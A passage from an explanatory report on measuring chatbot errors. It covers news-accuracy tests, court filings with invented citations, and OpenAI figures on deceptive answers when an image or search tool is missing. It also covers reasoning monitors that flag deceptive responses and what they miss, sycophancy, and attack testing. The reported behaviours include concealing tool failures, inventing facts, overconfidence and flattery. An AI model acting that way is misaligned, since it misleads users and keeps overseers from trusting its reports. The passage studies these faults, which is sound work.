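The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Both the products and the news changed in that time, so the comparison does not show what caused the improvement.

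In August 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. It asked before and after publishing its own articles about the claims, and several models gave misinformation both times.

Full Fact's result shows that a chatbot with web search does not reliably use a published correction, even though the correction addresses the exact claim and anyone can read it. The chatbot may not search, may find a page that repeats the claim, or may fail to use the correction it finds. Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people, so its test is closer to OpenAI's flagged conversations than to ordinary ones.

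### Court cases with invented citations

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents that cite cases a chatbot invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

The entries are good evidence that invented citations get past people with a strong reason to check them. They do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used a chatbot. If twice as many lawyers use one and it invents citations half as often, the number of bad filings stays the same. The count also rises when judges and opposing lawyers check more carefully, and it leaves out invented citations that a lawyer removed before filing or that nobody noticed. Since a decision may come months after the filing, a new entry may concern a model that its developer has already replaced.

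Invented cases are easier to prove than most errors because a court can establish that the cited case does not exist. A real case cited for the wrong state may go unnoticed, so the database probably under-represents errors caused by incomplete questions.

### Incomplete prompts in these measures

Representative samples of ChatGPT use should contain incomplete prompts about as often as users write them. Such prompts made up more than 23% of requests in the older sample that Herlihy and colleagues examined. But OpenAI's checking model checks answers for factual errors, so accurate facts about mobile phones can pass even if the user meant landlines. A clarifying question would also pass because it makes no factual claims, and the figures don't count it separately.

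Flagged conversations might include some of these cases, but only where the user noticed the wrong assumption.

OpenAI tests missing information separately. OpenAI reports the following results for GPT-5 with reasoning and its predecessor:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers when the image in question is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when the search tool is broken | 61% | 11% |
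| Abstained when it should have (*AbstentionBench*) | 44% | 53% |

In training, OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools and rewarded the model for admitting it could not do the task. The two largest improvements are on tests that closely resemble this training. The improvement was much smaller on *AbstentionBench*, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. GPT-5 still failed to abstain on nearly half of them.

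The gains are not always stable. OpenAI at first found GPT-5.2 more likely than earlier models to invent an answer about a missing image. Some of the prompts required a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed that instruction instead of saying the image was missing. An operator that requires a chatbot to reply with only a number or a category may therefore prevent it from reporting missing information.

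OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra takes a more selective approach, using context to fill ordinary gaps and asking a focused question when the answer could change the result. The announcement gives examples of this but no rate of wrong assumptions. OpenAI's system card reports that when the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

### Better monitoring or a better model

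Two of OpenAI's measurements are closer to live use than the factual tests. Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI tried it with some ChatGPT users and used automatic monitors to check the model's reasoning in a large sample of the traffic. The monitors classified 1.6% of its responses as deceptive, slightly less than for GPT-5 and significantly less than for GPT-5.1. This category includes invented facts and citations, and final answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. The monitors can detect a guess that is visible in the model's reasoning, but probably not a false belief or an assumption that doesn't appear there.

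A similar check of GPT-5.5 shows how easily such estimates can be distorted. OpenAI took representative conversations, generated a new final reply for each and labelled it automatically. The results suggested that invented facts had increased, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details caused false alarms. Even when the same older model wrote both sets of replies, the rates for the regenerated replies differed from those for the originals.

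The other live measurement concerns sycophancy. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI scored replies to representative conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5. In early live tests, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The score on stored prompts had fallen by 64%, so the offline test predicted the live result fairly well in this case. The results are encouraging for training against known faults, but GPT-5 was also a new model, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

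The same uncertainty applies to every reduction in factual errors described here, as well as to DoorDash's reported reductions and GOV.UK Chat's gain in accuracy. In GPT-5, a program called a router chose which version of the model would answer each message, and OpenAI kept training the router on feedback such as users' preferences and measured correctness. The published error rates are for the individual versions, so they do not show whether the router's training reduced errors.

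GPT-6.2 made fewer errors on flagged questions but showed no clear change elsewhere. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI had corrected reported failures without making the model more accurate in general, but the selection of flagged prompts could also produce it without any correction. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could train two copies of one model, one with the flagged conversations and one without, and compare them on new prompts and on flagged conversations that neither copy had seen. It already does something similar in security testing. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, half the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training, to see whether the model's defences also worked against unfamiliar attacks.
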